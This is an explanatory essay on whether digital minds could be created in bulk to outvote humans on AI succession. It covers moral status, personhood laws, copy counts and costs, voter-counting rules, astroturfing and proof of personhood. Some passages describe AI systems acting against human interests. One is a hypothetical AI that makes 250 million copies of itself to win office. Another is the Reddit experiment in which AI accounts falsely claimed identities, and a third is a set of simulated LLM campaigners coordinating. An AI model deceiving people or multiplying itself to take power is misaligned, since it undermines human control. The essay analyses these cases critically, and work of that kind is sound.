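# Creating digital minds to win a vote on AI succession

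## What manufacturing stakeholders means

Manufacturing stakeholders means creating beings with real interests so that their votes or preferences will favour an outcome their maker already wants. With human beings the method is slow and unreliable, because children take about eighteen years to reach voting age and may not vote as intended. It could become practical with digital minds, which run on computer hardware and are assumed here to have interests that matter morally. The outcome considered here is AI succession, in which AI systems take over from humanity as the main holders of power, or replace humanity altogether.

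Suppose a country of one million voters is about to hold a referendum on handing its future to AI systems, and the proposal is set to lose by 600,000 votes to 400,000. A company that wants it to pass then starts up 250,000 digital minds on its own servers, which it has shaped to genuinely care about AI succession. They know the arguments and would be dismayed to see the proposal fail, and nobody has to bribe them or tell them how to vote. The law gives every person one vote, and the electoral office accepts that the digital minds are persons. The proposal passes by 650,000 votes to 600,000, without any forged ballots or any human voter changing sides.

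The company in this story is the backer, a term for any person, firm, state or AI that pays for the new minds and chooses what they want. The million who already had a say are the incumbents. The franchise is the right to vote and the rules for who has it, and the roll is the list of those entitled to vote in a given decision. The incumbents have suffered dilution, because each still has one vote, but out of 1.25 million instead of one million. Political theorists also speak of the demos, meaning those who ought to have a say, whether or not they are on the roll. The new minds are on the roll, but people would still argue afterwards about whether they belong to the demos.

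The backer's move is a kind of packing, which means adding members to a deciding body to change its decision. It is easily confused with a Sybil attack, in which one actor uses false identities to pose as many. If the 250,000 were chatbots with false identities, the company would have carried out a Sybil attack, and the remedy would be to remove them. But in the case described, the 250,000 are real new individuals, each with something to lose.

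### Who wants succession, and who does not

Some people who work on AI expect succession and welcome it. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession to digital intelligence or to augmented humans is inevitable. He reasoned that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He encouraged people to think positively about succession.

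A moral case for succession starts from welfare. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) lists ways in which a digital mind might get far more well-being than a human from the same resources. It could need fewer resources to stay alive, think thousands of times faster, and enjoy pleasures that human brains cannot produce. If such beings already existed, a simple utilitarian would have to give them everything and let humanity perish once it stopped being useful. Shulman and Bostrom instead prefer a split in which digital minds get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent, because the total would be so vast that humans might still find the result more than 90 per cent as good as having everything. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023) tentatively suggests that superintelligent digital minds should exist and play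 a major role in shaping the future, while existing humanity keeps control of a significant share of resources, perhaps a tenth. Whether this arrangement counts as succession depends on who controls the remaining resources.

On the other side, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely, and strong public buy-in. A backer of AI succession could try to meet a condition like public buy-in by adding digital minds to the public. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that granting personhood to frontier AI systems would be "both unjustified and disastrous". The paper opposes AI personhood rather than succession as such, but it discusses loss of human control among the harms. Its recommendations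 include control by natural persons and building AI that is not conscious, which would rule out manufacturing stakeholders if everyone did it.

### Digital minds and moral status

Bostrom and Shulman use the standard definition of moral status, under which a thing has it if the thing or its interests matter morally, to some degree, for its own sake. On most views, a dog has moral status and a thermostat does not. They argue that software could have it based on the substrate-independence thesis, which is the claim that conscious experience depends on the right computational structure and not on the material that carries it. If that is true, a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious, and some AI systems built quite differently from brains might be too.

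Bostrom and Shulman also propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if they came into existence in different ways. If this is right, nobody can dismiss the company's 250,000 minds as lesser beings merely because they were made to order. Equal moral status does not by itself require equal votes, however. Bostrom and Shulman hold that the law may have practical reasons to treat beings of equal status differently. For example, a society might limit the political power of copies produced by illegal mass-replication to remove the incentive for making them.

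All of this is disputed. Hoel and Aguirre do not rule out artificial consciousness, but they think current artificial neural networks are unlikely to have it, given their architecture. They add that even a conscious frontier system would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, and that the swarm-like way such systems run makes this problem worse. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) states that no present system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. It also cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance that AI will come to have "inner experience" of some kind in the next ten years was 25 to 30 per cent. These are guesses about a loosely worded question, and inner experience may fall well short of what a claim to vote would need. Still, the estimate is too high to dismiss the opening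 case as fantasy.

The argument about manufactured stakeholders therefore depends on whether digital minds can have moral status. If none can, the company has merely stuffed the ballot box. If some can, and nobody can tell which, the electoral office has a harder job than the one in the story, because it would have to rule on each applicant's status, and the referendum would depend on its rulings.

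### Creating, designing and counting

The company made some minds and shaped what they want, and the polity then counted their votes. Different considerations apply to each of these three acts, though people tend to conflate them and give a single verdict on all of them.

Objections to creating minds mostly concern the lives those minds will lead and the burden they place on everybody else. Bostrom and Shulman hold that whoever creates a digital mind must consider its welfare, and that regulators must stop firms and states from creating minds whose lives would not be good enough. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. They expect that societies would soon restrict reproduction, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond or by issuing a limited number of permits. These concerns are unrelated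 to elections. A firm might copy one excellent digital accountant a hundred thousand times because it needs accounts done. The original and all its copies, including copies of copies, form a lineage, and a large lineage could swing a later vote even if nobody intended it to.

Designing minds to hold particular preferences raises a question about autonomy. Bostrom and Shulman do not think it generally wrong to give an AI specific motivations, though some ways of doing so may be wrong. They warn that consent is a poor safeguard when someone has engineered it. They would also rather society created minds whose preferences, taken together, do not clash strongly with those of the existing population. A pro-succession bloc built for an electorate that opposes succession would not meet that standard. They compare shaping digital minds with raising children. Every culture teaches its children to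 respect certain norms, but a proposal to instil particular dispositions by editing sperm and eggs would meet much more resistance. A backer of succession with access to digital minds already registered to vote could also rewrite their goals, without adding any voters.

Someone who backs AI succession can create digital minds, but the polity decides whether those minds get a vote. A state might give the vote to digital minds that nobody built for political ends. It might also protect digital minds from cruelty and deletion without letting them vote, as states now do with resident foreigners and children.

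Someone could consistently believe that the company did nothing wrong by creating 250,000 happy beings, that it did wrong by deciding their politics in advance, and that the state must still count their votes because they are persons and persons have a legal right to vote. Someone else could accept the first two claims and reject the third. The moral argument depends on whether wrongdoing in how a voter was created makes that voter's vote illegitimate.

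### Bostrom and Shulman's dilemma

Bostrom and Shulman argue in the *Propositions* that once someone can produce large numbers of minds that will reliably support any chosen cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

Creating digital minds can win a vote only if the minds are cheap to make in large numbers, their makers can settle in advance what they will support, and each has a vote equal to anyone else's. When all three conditions hold, whoever will pay for the biggest bloc wins the election. Progress in AI may well satisfy the first two, so to prevent this outcome the law would have to block one of them or change how much each mind's vote counts.

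Both options have drawbacks. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that limits on creation would infringe the freedom to have children if a state applied them to humans. The limits would also be hard to enforce, because a digital mind can come into existence unseen on a private computer. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would therefore need to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing such minds, including by monitoring privately owned computers.

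Changing the voting rules avoids the surveillance but gives up equal votes for all persons. Shulman and Bostrom mention a rule under which people who duplicate themselves must share their voting power with their copies. A polity could instead set a date after which newcomers, including minds created later, cannot join the voter roll for that decision. Under either rule, some beings who are assumed to be full persons get a smaller say than others, or none.

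Another option is to leave both freedoms alone and accept the result. Bostrom and Shulman reject it because unregulated competition would override the values of existing governments and electorates in favour of whatever reproduces fastest in the short run. A committed supporter of succession might not mind that. The dilemma applies only to people who think an election should depend on something other than spending on creating minds.

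The term also applies to "any cause", including the human one. Shulman and Bostrom consider how people could keep their rights once digital minds outnumber them. One approach they raise is to create a supermajority of contented digital minds who are motivated to uphold those rights, and to design later generations the same way. This is the company's method, used to protect existing humans. Anyone who condemns the company for its method rather than its goal has to condemn this approach as well or find a relevant difference.

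### The law as of December 2026

No AI system has a vote anywhere. Kalantry (2025) writes in *Legal Personhood of Potential People* that no court has granted an AI legal personhood, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Several US states have passed laws to prevent this.

Idaho acted first with *House Bill 720* (Idaho Legislature, 2022), which provides that artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". Utah's *Legal personhood restricted* (Utah Legislature, 2024), in force since 1 May 2024, is broader. It prohibits governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI and ten other categories, including weather and astronomical objects. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which litigates on behalf of animals, has challenged the Utah law as a breach of the separation of powers, and The Regulatory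 Review reported in June 2026 that the case was still pending.

North Dakota often appears on the same list, but its 2023 law does less. Liebman (2026) explains in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that legislators dropped the original prohibition and instead defined "person" for the purpose of interpreting the state code. The definition excludes AI but does not forbid a later grant of personhood. Tennessee took a similar route in 2026. FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking service, reports that the measure was entered as Public Chapter 781 on 28 April and summarises it as clarifying that "person" in the state code does not include AI, software, computer hardware or any type of machine.

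Other proposals have stalled or are at an earlier stage. Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, but it seems not to have become law, since High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a measure on AI in schools as one of the only exceptions to the state's lack of AI rules. In June, The Regulatory Review listed bills as pending in Ohio, Missouri, South Carolina and Washington. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic representative in Kentucky, announced a bill in September.

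Sponsors of these bills talk mostly about companies that might shift liability onto their software, and about campaigns to give rights to rivers and animals. Fear of mass-produced voters has had little to do with the bills, though elections did come up in Tennessee. *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), from the state's House Republicans, cited attempts in Wyoming and abroad to run AI systems for public office. Kalantry, who corresponded with the Idaho sponsor and interviewed the Utah one, finds in both states the belief that personhood for anything other than *Homo sapiens* dilutes the rights of humans. This resembles the incumbents' complaint in the opening case, though the legislators were not thinking about voting.

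These statutes only indirectly affect whether AIs would be counted in a vote, because legal personhood does not by itself confer the right to vote. Idaho and Utah both treat corporations as legal persons, but corporations do not vote in their state elections. Barring AI personhood blocks the most obvious route to AI voting rights, though a later legislature could repeal the bar by ordinary majority. The Idaho and Utah provisions also would not stop a company from creating 250,000 minds and deciding what they want.

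## How cheap copying breaks one person, one vote

The company in the opening case started more minds than it needed. With 400,000 votes for its proposal and 600,000 against, 200,001 new supporters would have been enough. In any vote, the number a backer needs depends on how many incumbents vote (N), what share of them already support the proposal (s), and what share of all votes the proposal must win (q). If the backer adds C minds that all vote yes, the yes votes come to sN + C out of a total of N + C. That is more than the share q when

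C > N(q − s)/(1 − q)

In a larger country with 10 million human voters, 30 per cent of whom favour AI succession, the proposal would start with 3 million votes for and 7 million against.

| Share of votes required | Copies needed (just over) | Doublings from one mind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple majority | 4 million | 22 |
| Two thirds | 11 million | 24 |
| 90 per cent | 60 million | 26 |
| 99 per cent | 690 million | 30 |

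With 7 million opponents, the backer needs more than 14 million voters in total to make them less than half, more than 21 million to make them less than a third, and more than 70 million to make them less than a tenth.

A backer can reach these numbers quickly by doubling. Starting from one mind, 22 rounds produce 4,194,304. Raising the threshold from a simple majority to 90 per cent multiplies the number of copies by 15 but adds only four rounds. If a round took an hour, the backer would finish in 26 hours instead of 22. So a supermajority rule makes packing more expensive but hardly slows it down. The main limit is hardware, since every copy needs something to run on. Shulman and Bostrom point out that builders can keep adding computers as long as the output pays for them.

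The calculation leaves out the backlash that the copying might provoke. But even if all 10 million incumbents voted no in response, the backer would need just over 10 million copies for a simple majority, which takes 24 doublings instead of the planned 22.

A unanimity rule does stop the backer. As the required share q approaches 1, the number of copies needed grows without limit, and under unanimity no number of copies can outvote a single human who says no. But the rule also gives a veto to every new mind on the roll, so anyone who wants to block a decision can create one mind that objects to it. Even without digital minds, 10 million humans would rarely agree unanimously on anything.

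High thresholds short of unanimity have a milder form of this problem. Suppose 95 per cent of the 10 million humans support a measure that needs 90 per cent. An opponent can defeat it by creating about 556,000 copies that vote no. Raising the threshold means a measure's backer needs more copies to pass it and an opponent needs fewer to block it, so the rule's effect depends on how the question is worded. If AI succession were already under way and humans needed 90 per cent to halt it, the high threshold would help the backer of succession.

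### When both sides copy

Opponents of succession can make copies too. In *Voting Rights and Reproductive Rights for Artificial Intelligences*, the science fiction writer Stone imagines a seventeen-year-old AI that wants to be president of the United States and makes 250 million copies of itself. Eighteen years later the copies are old enough to vote, and they elect the original even if every human votes against it. Stone adds that other AIs might copy themselves in huge numbers to stop it.

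If the opponents make A copies, the backer needs

C > N(q − s)/(1 − q) + A × q/(1 − q)

At a simple majority, the backer in the 10-million-voter example needs one copy for each opposing copy, plus 4 million. At two thirds it needs two for each, plus 11 million, and at 90 per cent it needs nine for each, plus 60 million. The humans' opinions affect only the added number, which stays fixed however many copies the opponents make. If the opponents make a billion copies and a simple majority is required, the backer wins with just over 1.004 billion, and the 10 million humans cast about half a per cent of the votes. The humans still decide the result if the two sides finish within 4 million copies of each other, but otherwise the side that can run more copies wins.

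The chips needed to run four million brain-sized minds would cost about $18 billion, by a rough calculation from figures in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026). A computer might need about 10¹⁵ operations per second to do what a human brain does, and one Nvidia B200 chip can perform about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ at a precision common in AI work, so four million minds would take about 900,000 chips. Shiller estimates that the world produces the equivalent of about 5 million B200s a year and that spending on leading hardware was roughly $100 billion in 2025, which works out to about $20,000 a chip.

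A mind might need far less computing power. Shiller also uses Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023, as a benchmark, because a better-designed system of that size could be a mind. On that benchmark, the 4 million minds would need about 1,250 chips, costing $25 million. Both totals assume that the chips run at their peak speed, which real systems do not reach, and exclude buildings, cooling and electricity. A 90 per cent threshold would multiply either total by 15.

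The backer could cut costs by renting the chips for the period around the vote instead of buying them. It could also run the minds slowly. Schwitzgebel raises this possibility in *Strange Intelligence* for AI persons who want many duplicates or children on a limited budget. At a hundredth of normal speed, the brain-sized bloc would need about $180 million worth of chips. Each mind would have a hundredth as many thoughts and experiences in a year, but it would still have one vote unless the law weighted votes by speed.

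The gap between $18 billion and $25 million means that if a small mind and a brain-sized mind each get one vote, the same money buys about 700 times as many votes in small minds. Both sides would then want to build the smallest mind the electoral office would accept as a person. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves at will, countries would amend their constitutions so that elections would not be decided by who could pay for the most "voting-clones".

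### Why human births are different

People have always been able to add voters by having children, and this has not broken one person, one vote. The philosopher Schwitzgebel gives some of the reasons: pregnancy is a burden, babies take a lot of expensive work, and they cannot have babies of their own for at least 15 to 20 years.

Human families are bad at packing an electorate even when they try, partly because children grow up to disagree with their parents. If only a share p of the newcomers vote as the backer hopes, the number needed rises to N(q − s)/(p − q). If p is 70 per cent, the backer in the running example needs 10 million newcomers for a simple majority, instead of 4 million, and 110 million for two thirds. No number of newcomers is enough to reach a 90 per cent threshold, because only 70 per cent of them vote for the proposal.

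Copies of a digital mind start out identical, but they have separate experiences and may come to disagree, which limits what a backer can do with them. A backer that makes its copies just before the vote gives them little time to diverge. Schwitzgebel imagines a wealthy AI person who makes a million duplicates just in time to register for the November elections. In the 10-million-voter country, a million reliable copies would win any simple-majority vote in which more than 45 per cent of humans were already in favour. He adds that the same person could make a million duplicates the day before a census, which would affect whatever the state allocates by population.

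Limiting the rate of copying could still allow rapid growth. Schwitzgebel points out that if each AI person could split only once a year, the population could still double every year, a thousandfold increase in a decade. Under that limit, a backer with 4,000 loyal minds could have about 4.1 million after ten years. A waiting period before new minds could vote would delay this but not prevent it. Schwitzgebel suggests that designers might make reproduction slow and demanding for AI persons, as it is for humans, though he accepts that this could seem needlessly restrictive to the AI persons.

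Digital populations can also turn over much faster than human ones. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to erase "obsolete" minds and run newer editions on the same hardware. If those minds could vote, an employer that updated its workforce would replace part of the electorate, perhaps within days and without making the electorate larger.

### How many digital minds there might be

A backer could make minds for a vote or use minds that firms had already built for other reasons. Shiller estimates how many of these there might be. He counts an AI system as a digital mind if it shows enough of five observable traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in open-ended environments, the capacity to learn and grow, and general intelligence. He does not try to settle whether such systems are conscious or have moral status, so some of them may have no interests that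 matter morally.

Shiller estimates the number of digital minds in two ways. The first uses guesses about when possible products, such as virtual friends, research assistants, game characters and robot labourers, will work and how many people will adopt them. The median guesses add up to 4.8 million digital minds in 2030, 253 million in 2035 and 1.34 billion in 2050. The second multiplies the world's supply of AI chips by the fraction assumed to run digital minds, then divides by the computing power each mind needs. With moderate growth in chip supply, a fraction of 0.01 per cent and the small Llama benchmark, this gives 44 million minds in 2030 and 532 million in 2035.

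Shiller concludes that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. The first date looks early for a central estimate. His median passes 100 million only after 2030, while his mean for 2030 is 265 million because a few extreme scenarios raise it. The second method also depends heavily on how much computing a mind needs. If each one needs as much as a human brain, the estimate for 2030 falls from 44 million minds to about 62,000.

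For elections, the main gap in Shiller's estimates is that they have no category for minds made to vote. He also leaves out AI agents that reproduce on their own, which he says could become very numerous. He does not expect computing power to be the main constraint on most uses, which suggests that spare capacity would be available to anyone with a reason to use it, such as winning a close referendum.

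In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts to assume that the first digital mind, defined as a computer system capable of subjective experience, would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The experts then estimated how long it would take for all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity (the capacity to be benefited or harmed) of a given number of humans. The median answers were one year to match 1,000 humans, two years for a million, five years for a billion and ten years for a trillion.

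These answers are weaker evidence about votes than they look. Respondents estimated welfare capacity rather than the number of minds, and a few enormous minds could match a billion humans and still cast only a few votes. The assumption about 2040 also matters, because respondents gave a median probability of only 40 per cent to any digital mind existing by then. Some reasoned in their written answers that if the first one does arrive that early, digital minds are probably easy to make. Opinions also varied widely. Even after Caviola and Saad excluded people who answered "never", the mean time to match a billion humans was 89 years. They warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds likely or important, and several respondents called their own answers to this question highly speculative.

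Still, the experts' reasons for expecting fast growth apply to a backer too. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy, so whoever trains the first digital mind will probably have enough chips to run thousands or millions of copies. Respondents expected companies to lead production in the first decade. They also expected public support for giving digital minds full civil rights to remain limited during that time, so a very large population of them might exist for years before any could vote.

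### What counts as one voter

So far anyone could look up C, but with digital minds its value may be unclear. Shulman and Bostrom observe in a footnote that an exact copy of a mind might be a new person or the original person running in a second place. If it is the original person, the backer who makes 4 million copies has added no voters.

Suppose the backer runs a million near-identical copies of one mind in the country of 10 million humans, and each copy holds ten conversations at once. The electoral office has to decide which unit gets a vote. It could choose the conversation, the instance (a single running copy of the program), the model (the trained system all the instances share), or the whole lineage of the original mind. Or it could ignore the software and give a vote to each coherent set of beliefs and desires.

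| Unit that gets one vote | Votes for the million copies | Total support for succession |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | 10 million | 65 per cent |
| Running instance | 1 million | 36 per cent |
| Model | 1 | 30 per cent |
| Lineage | 1 | 30 per cent |
| Coherent set of beliefs and desires | 1 at first, up to 1 million as they diverge | 30 to 36 per cent |

The same digital minds on the same hardware win the referendum by a wide margin if each conversation counts as one voter, but lose under every other way of counting voters.

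Current AI systems do not divide neatly into instances, although counting instances seems the most natural choice because each is a separate process with its own experiences. Schwitzgebel traces much of the difficulty, which David Chalmers and Shiller among others have written about, to the way language models spread their processing over many processors, each of which handles many conversations at once. In his own estimates, Shiller counts from the user's side, so one model serving as a virtual friend to a hundred people counts as a hundred minds. That suits a study of how people will live with AI, but as an electoral rule it would let a firm add voters by opening more chat windows.

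If each model gets one vote, a million copies of a mind must share that vote with every other mind that runs on the same model, including any that oppose succession. The rule is also easy to evade. Schwitzgebel notes that someone making duplicates could introduce random or deliberate variation, which blurs the line between copying a mind and creating a new one. A backer of succession could alter each copy slightly and present them to the electoral office as a million different models.

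Counting by lineage deals with that trick, because a slightly altered copy still descends from the original, but it gives odd results once copies grow apart. Schwitzgebel describes Shriya, an AI person with a robot body, who has a duplicate made of herself. One Shriya works as a scientist while the other stays at home with their newborn, and over time they become very different people. He argues that if the duplicate is stateless and voteless, she is not fully equal with the original. Making the two share one vote would be less harsh but open to a similar objection. Reproduction also makes lineages harder to count. Schwitzgebel imagines AI infants whose starting parameters blend those of two parents, and parents who pick a ready-made adolescent from a library and vary it. Each infant would have two lineages, and thousands of otherwise unrelated families might share the lineage of a popular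 adolescent.

The remaining option is to count sets of goals. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) defends a version of this for a different purpose, deciding whom to punish or sue when AI agents cause harm. In its opening example, an AI agent makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a household's internet connection. The paper argues that whether they count as one agent or eighteen depends on what the copies want. It illustrates this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, and the law should treat them as two agents. But if each twin is equally happy when either gets her way, one will gladly take the blame for the other, and the law should treat them as one.

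If this test were applied to voting, a million copies that wanted only AI succession, and didn't care which of them survived, would count as one agent with one vote. But a backer could get around the test by giving each copy private concerns, such as its own friends, its own work and a wish to go on living. The copies would then count as a million agents who happen to agree about succession, much like the members of a political party. They would also more plausibly be persons and have more to lose, so it would be harder to dismiss the evasion as a trick.

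Arbel and colleagues propose a way for suitable units to form without an official inspecting anyone's goals. They would let AIs run "A-corps", human-owned legal entities that can hold property and be sued. The AIs in charge of an A-corp would have good reason to keep out any AI with different goals, since it might waste the assets. Over time, each A-corp should act as one coherent agent. This works for property because dividing an A-corp in two also divides its assets, so nobody gains by splitting. If each A-corp had a vote, one that split would gain an extra vote and lose almost nothing, so A-corps would have an incentive to split.

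Another proposal, which Schwitzgebel attributes to Leonard Dung and Chris Register, is to resolve some puzzles about AI identity by looking at self-concern, a belief-like attitude about which future being is oneself. He objects that an extremely self-sacrificing AI might have too little self-concern to count as anyone, that a deluded one might extend its self-concern to a coffee mug, and that self-concern comes in degrees. An election adds another difficulty, because a backer that can choose what its minds want can presumably also choose which beings they regard as themselves.

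In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) use the political philosopher John Rawls's definition of a person as someone capable of a sense of justice and of forming and pursuing a view of what is good in life. They argue that a future AI system could meet this definition even without consciousness, though they do not think any current system does. In their view, "one person, one vote" presupposes that persons are fairly discrete and easy to count, which human bodies make true enough for political purposes. If a system can copy itself at will and merge with its copies or with other systems, they doubt there is a clear answer to how many persons it contains.

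They do not take this as a reason to deny that such systems could be persons. They think political philosophy would have to change to accommodate these systems, and they leave open how many votes each should have. An electoral office would have to settle the question by adopting some unit as a legal convention. The choice between counting conversations and counting instances could by itself decide the referendum, and both sides would know this when they argued about the rule.

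### Splitting, voting and merging

If digital minds can merge, the number of voters depends on when you count them. Suppose one mind splits into a thousand the night before an election, each copy votes, and they merge back into one the morning after. If every running instance has a vote, someone who was one person before the election and is one person again after it gets a thousand votes. The backer pays for a day's computing and has no new population to support afterwards.

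These temporary voters have a weaker claim than the 250,000 minds in the opening case, each of whom has a life that the result will affect. If the thousand expect to merge the next day, and regard the merged mind as themselves, they seem to share one future and one stake in it. Schwitzgebel describes an idea from the economist Robin Hanson that supports the same conclusion. Someone facing a hard choice could create a thousand duplicates of themselves in a virtual environment, give them time to think, and follow the majority's answer. If nine hundred agree, that is good evidence of what the original would have concluded after long thought. Since this is evidence about one person's judgement, it suggests that the duplicates should have one vote between them.

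But nobody can be sure in advance that the copies will merge. Some might decide overnight to go on living separately, which would give them a much better claim to votes of their own. If an electoral office gave the thousand copies one vote because they planned to merge, it would wrong any who stayed separate. Giving them a thousand votes in case they didn't merge would encourage everyone else to split before the next election.

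Giving each instance a vote would also discourage minds from merging before an election. Two long-separate minds that wanted to become one would lose a vote unless they waited until the polls closed. If registration took place on an earlier day, a mind could register as a thousand instances and merge before polling day. The election office would then have to decide whether the one mind that turned up could cast all thousand ballots.

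## Fake supporters and real new minds

Deciding how many votes a million copies should have is hard because the copies really exist. Astroturfing is the usual name for passing off an organised campaign as a spontaneous movement of ordinary people. In most such campaigns, the supporters do not exist or have never heard of the campaign. An official who uncovers one can discard the false supporters and count the rest. That would not work in the opening case, because the 250,000 minds there are real.

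### The net neutrality comments

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considered repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster service. It received more than 22 million public comments, a record. The New York Attorney General, Letitia James, investigated the comments and concluded that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported in *New York Attorney General*.

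| Who made the fake comments | Number | Position on repeal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firms working for a broadband industry group | More than 8.5 million | For |
| One 19-year-old in California | More than 7.7 million | Against |
| Unknown | More than 1.6 million | Against |

So slightly more of the fake comments opposed repeal than supported it. Those from the industry are better documented. A group called Broadband for America, whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on its campaign, or about 50 cents per fake comment. According to the attorney general's report, quoted in Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*, the group wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal.

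The group's campaign hired lead generators, companies that collect consumers' details for marketers. These firms were supposed to offer people rewards, such as discounted children's films, and ask them to join the campaign. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that nearly all of them made up the responses instead. They attached the comments to names and addresses they already had, and one firm used details stolen in a data breach. One comment used the name of a New York man who had died seven years earlier.

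James's office found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, so it did not find that they had broken New York law. Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million in 2021, and another three agreed to pay $615,000 in 2023.

Public comments are not votes, and the FCC did not have to follow the majority. But the industry's fakes were obviously wrong because they attributed opinions to real people who had never expressed them. Anyone could expose a fake by asking the person named. If the FCC had deleted all the fakes, it would still have had more than 4 million comments to read.

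### AI personas in politics

Large astroturfing campaigns used to be harder to hide than small ones. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues explain in *Puppets or partners?* (2026) that large campaigns needed templates, so platforms could easily flag thousands of identical messages. A language model can word every message differently.

Something like this may have happened in southern California in June 2025, when the region's air quality board was voting on fees to discourage gas heaters. More than 20,000 opposing comments arrived through CiviClick, which sells an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. The board usually gets no more than a handful of comments on an item. Staff wrote to a small sample of the people named as senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed they had sent a comment and three said they knew nothing about it. The board rejected the proposal 7–5.

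Government Technology's headline, *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, overstates the evidence. Five replies are not enough to show how many comments were fake, and nobody has established what the AI did. A federal prosecutor's threat to challenge the rules in court may also have influenced the decision. State lawmakers called for an investigation in March 2026, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) from the Sierra Club, which had supported the fees.

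In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. They fear a swarm could create a false impression of consensus, because people take cues from what others seem to think and assume those others reached their views independently.

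The best field evidence comes from an experiment that University of Zurich researchers ran on Reddit between November 2024 and March 2025 without telling the users. Their AI accounts argued with people on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where users invite others to change their minds. Language models guessed each user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts and wrote sixteen possible replies, and an AI judge chose one through a tournament. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that 33 accounts posted in *How Far Did They Go?*. In 43 per cent of the comments, the AI claimed an identity it did not have, such as a profession or a personal history. Reddit banned the accounts, and few people would say that the ban deprived anyone of a voice.

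*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated 40 ordinary users and 10 campaigners who were told to promote a candidate and a hashtag. When the campaigners knew only their goal, 82 per cent of their re-shares were of one another's posts. This rose to 96 per cent when they also knew who their teammates were, and was 94 per cent when they held regular discussions to agree on a strategy. Ordinary users also re-shared campaign posts more, from an average of 0.75 times per post when the campaigners knew only their goal to 1.02 when they knew their teammates and 1.19 when they held discussions.

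This study was small, with three runs of each version, and its "ordinary users" were also language models. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated campaigns with up to 100,000 agents, but they measured changes in simulated attitudes and do not claim to estimate real persuasion. Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, which predated generative AI, had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, according to research that Schroeder and colleagues cite. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* described the full capabilities of swarms as still emerging.

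The company's minds need no orders about how to vote. The result about teammates suggests that they might also organise a campaign without orders if they knew who was on their side. An investigator who looked for instructions from the company might therefore find none.

### Sybil attacks and proof of personhood

The computer scientist John Douceur described the Sybil attack in a 2002 paper on networks in which strangers' computers store files for one another. Such a network protects a file by keeping copies on several machines that are assumed to have different owners. The file is not safe if one owner is posing as all of them. Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, an attacker can always pose as several owners except under unrealistic conditions.

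One defence against fake supporters is to give every participant a computing task at the same moment, so that one machine posing as ten can't finish all ten tasks in time. But an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass as ten. The test also wouldn't stop a backer with enough hardware to run 250,000 minds and have each of them do the task.

Theorists have also looked for voting rules under which nobody gains by using false names, but the more common approach is to check identities. Proof-of-personhood schemes try to ensure that each person has only one account or vote. One type, the personhood credential, is meant to do this without revealing who the person is. A typical design works as follows:

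1. An applicant gives an issuer, such as a government office, evidence of being a real person, perhaps a passport or an iris scan.
2. The issuer checks that it has not already given this person a credential.
3. The issuer signs a digital credential, which the applicant keeps on a phone.
4. When a website asks for proof, the phone shows mathematically that it holds a valid credential, without revealing which one.
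5. The proof includes a code that stays the same whenever the person uses that website but is different on every other one. The website can therefore refuse a second account without being able to track the person elsewhere.

Such a scheme would have limited the 19-year-old in California to one FCC comment instead of 7.7 million. Schroeder and colleagues favour stronger identity checks but warn that "proof-of-human" is not a complete solution. Millions of people online lack identification, thieves can hijack verified accounts, and dissidents may need to stay anonymous. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, add that poor people might sell their credentials to wealthy AIs. An AI could then impersonate the seller and vote.

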